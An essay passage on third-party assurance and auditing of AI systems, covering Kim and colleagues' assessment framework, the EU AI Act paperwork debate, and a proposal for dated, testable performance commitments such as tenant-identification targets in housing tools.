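A certificate shows outsiders how a finished system performs, but someone has to talk to the people who built it to find out who chose its goals. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use the accounting term "assurance" for an evaluation that examines both the results and the process behind them. They use "audit" for an evaluation that concentrates on results and usually comes after release.

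Their framework gives outside assessors four tools. A chart shows who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use. There are interview questions for everyone from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects. Assessors use a rubric to compare the organisation's work with good practice, and a template to write a final report with recommendations.

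Interviews can reveal value choices that no document contains. The city's housing director might tell an assessor that families with children should get help first, while a developer says that the model ranks tenants only by their risk of losing their home. Both people did their jobs properly, but nobody turned the director's priority into a requirement. A test of the model's accuracy would not have found this mismatch.

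Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a tool that labels business documents at a large company and on one that allocates housing assistance at a public agency. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework works in different organisations and reveals problems specific to each system, and they conclude that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters. The evidence is limited so far because the researchers applied their own framework in both trials. A stronger test would be to send two independent teams to the same organisation and check whether they find the same undocumented choices. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results. San Francisco's school system is a reason for caution, since its designers had a stated value behind each part of the procedure.

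### Whether the record becomes paperwork

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus made largely cosmetic changes that gave the EU more time but didn't solve the problem. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) is instead worried about weak protection, but its findings also give some support to the view that the Act's duties will produce paperwork. In its interviews, the agency found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to systematically assess its risks to fundamental rights (FRA, 2025). If they have to fill in a form they don't know how to answer, they will probably copy someone else's answers.

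More documents don't necessarily lead to more accountability. Kim and colleagues cite research finding that AI audits rarely achieve accountability, partly because auditors focus on the model and neglect the organisation around it. Levy and Perl object that a description of a company's procedures contains no testable claim about the system.

The best argument for keeping records is that they have exposed real mistakes, such as those in the lung score's treatment of blood type O and in the Philadelphia forecasts. In both cases, someone compared a recorded number with what happened. The AI Act may produce such numbers, but mostly in files that only officials can open. Its value to outsiders will therefore depend heavily on whether the authorities have the staff and will to read them.

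The paperwork objection is strongest against entries that could never turn out to be false, such as "We considered fairness throughout the project." A commitment such as "In every district, the tool will find at least 70% of the tenants who lose their homes" can be tested, though the city may need months to agree on it. A two-page register of such commitments, dated before the test, would be more useful to an auditor than hundreds of pages about procedures, and a small company could afford to keep it.

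Commitments like these can also be too easy to meet. A provider that promises to find only 30% of the tenants will never have to admit failure, and if missing a target is embarrassing enough, every provider will promise 30%. The register therefore needs to record who agreed to the figure, which higher figures they considered, and what meeting those would have required.
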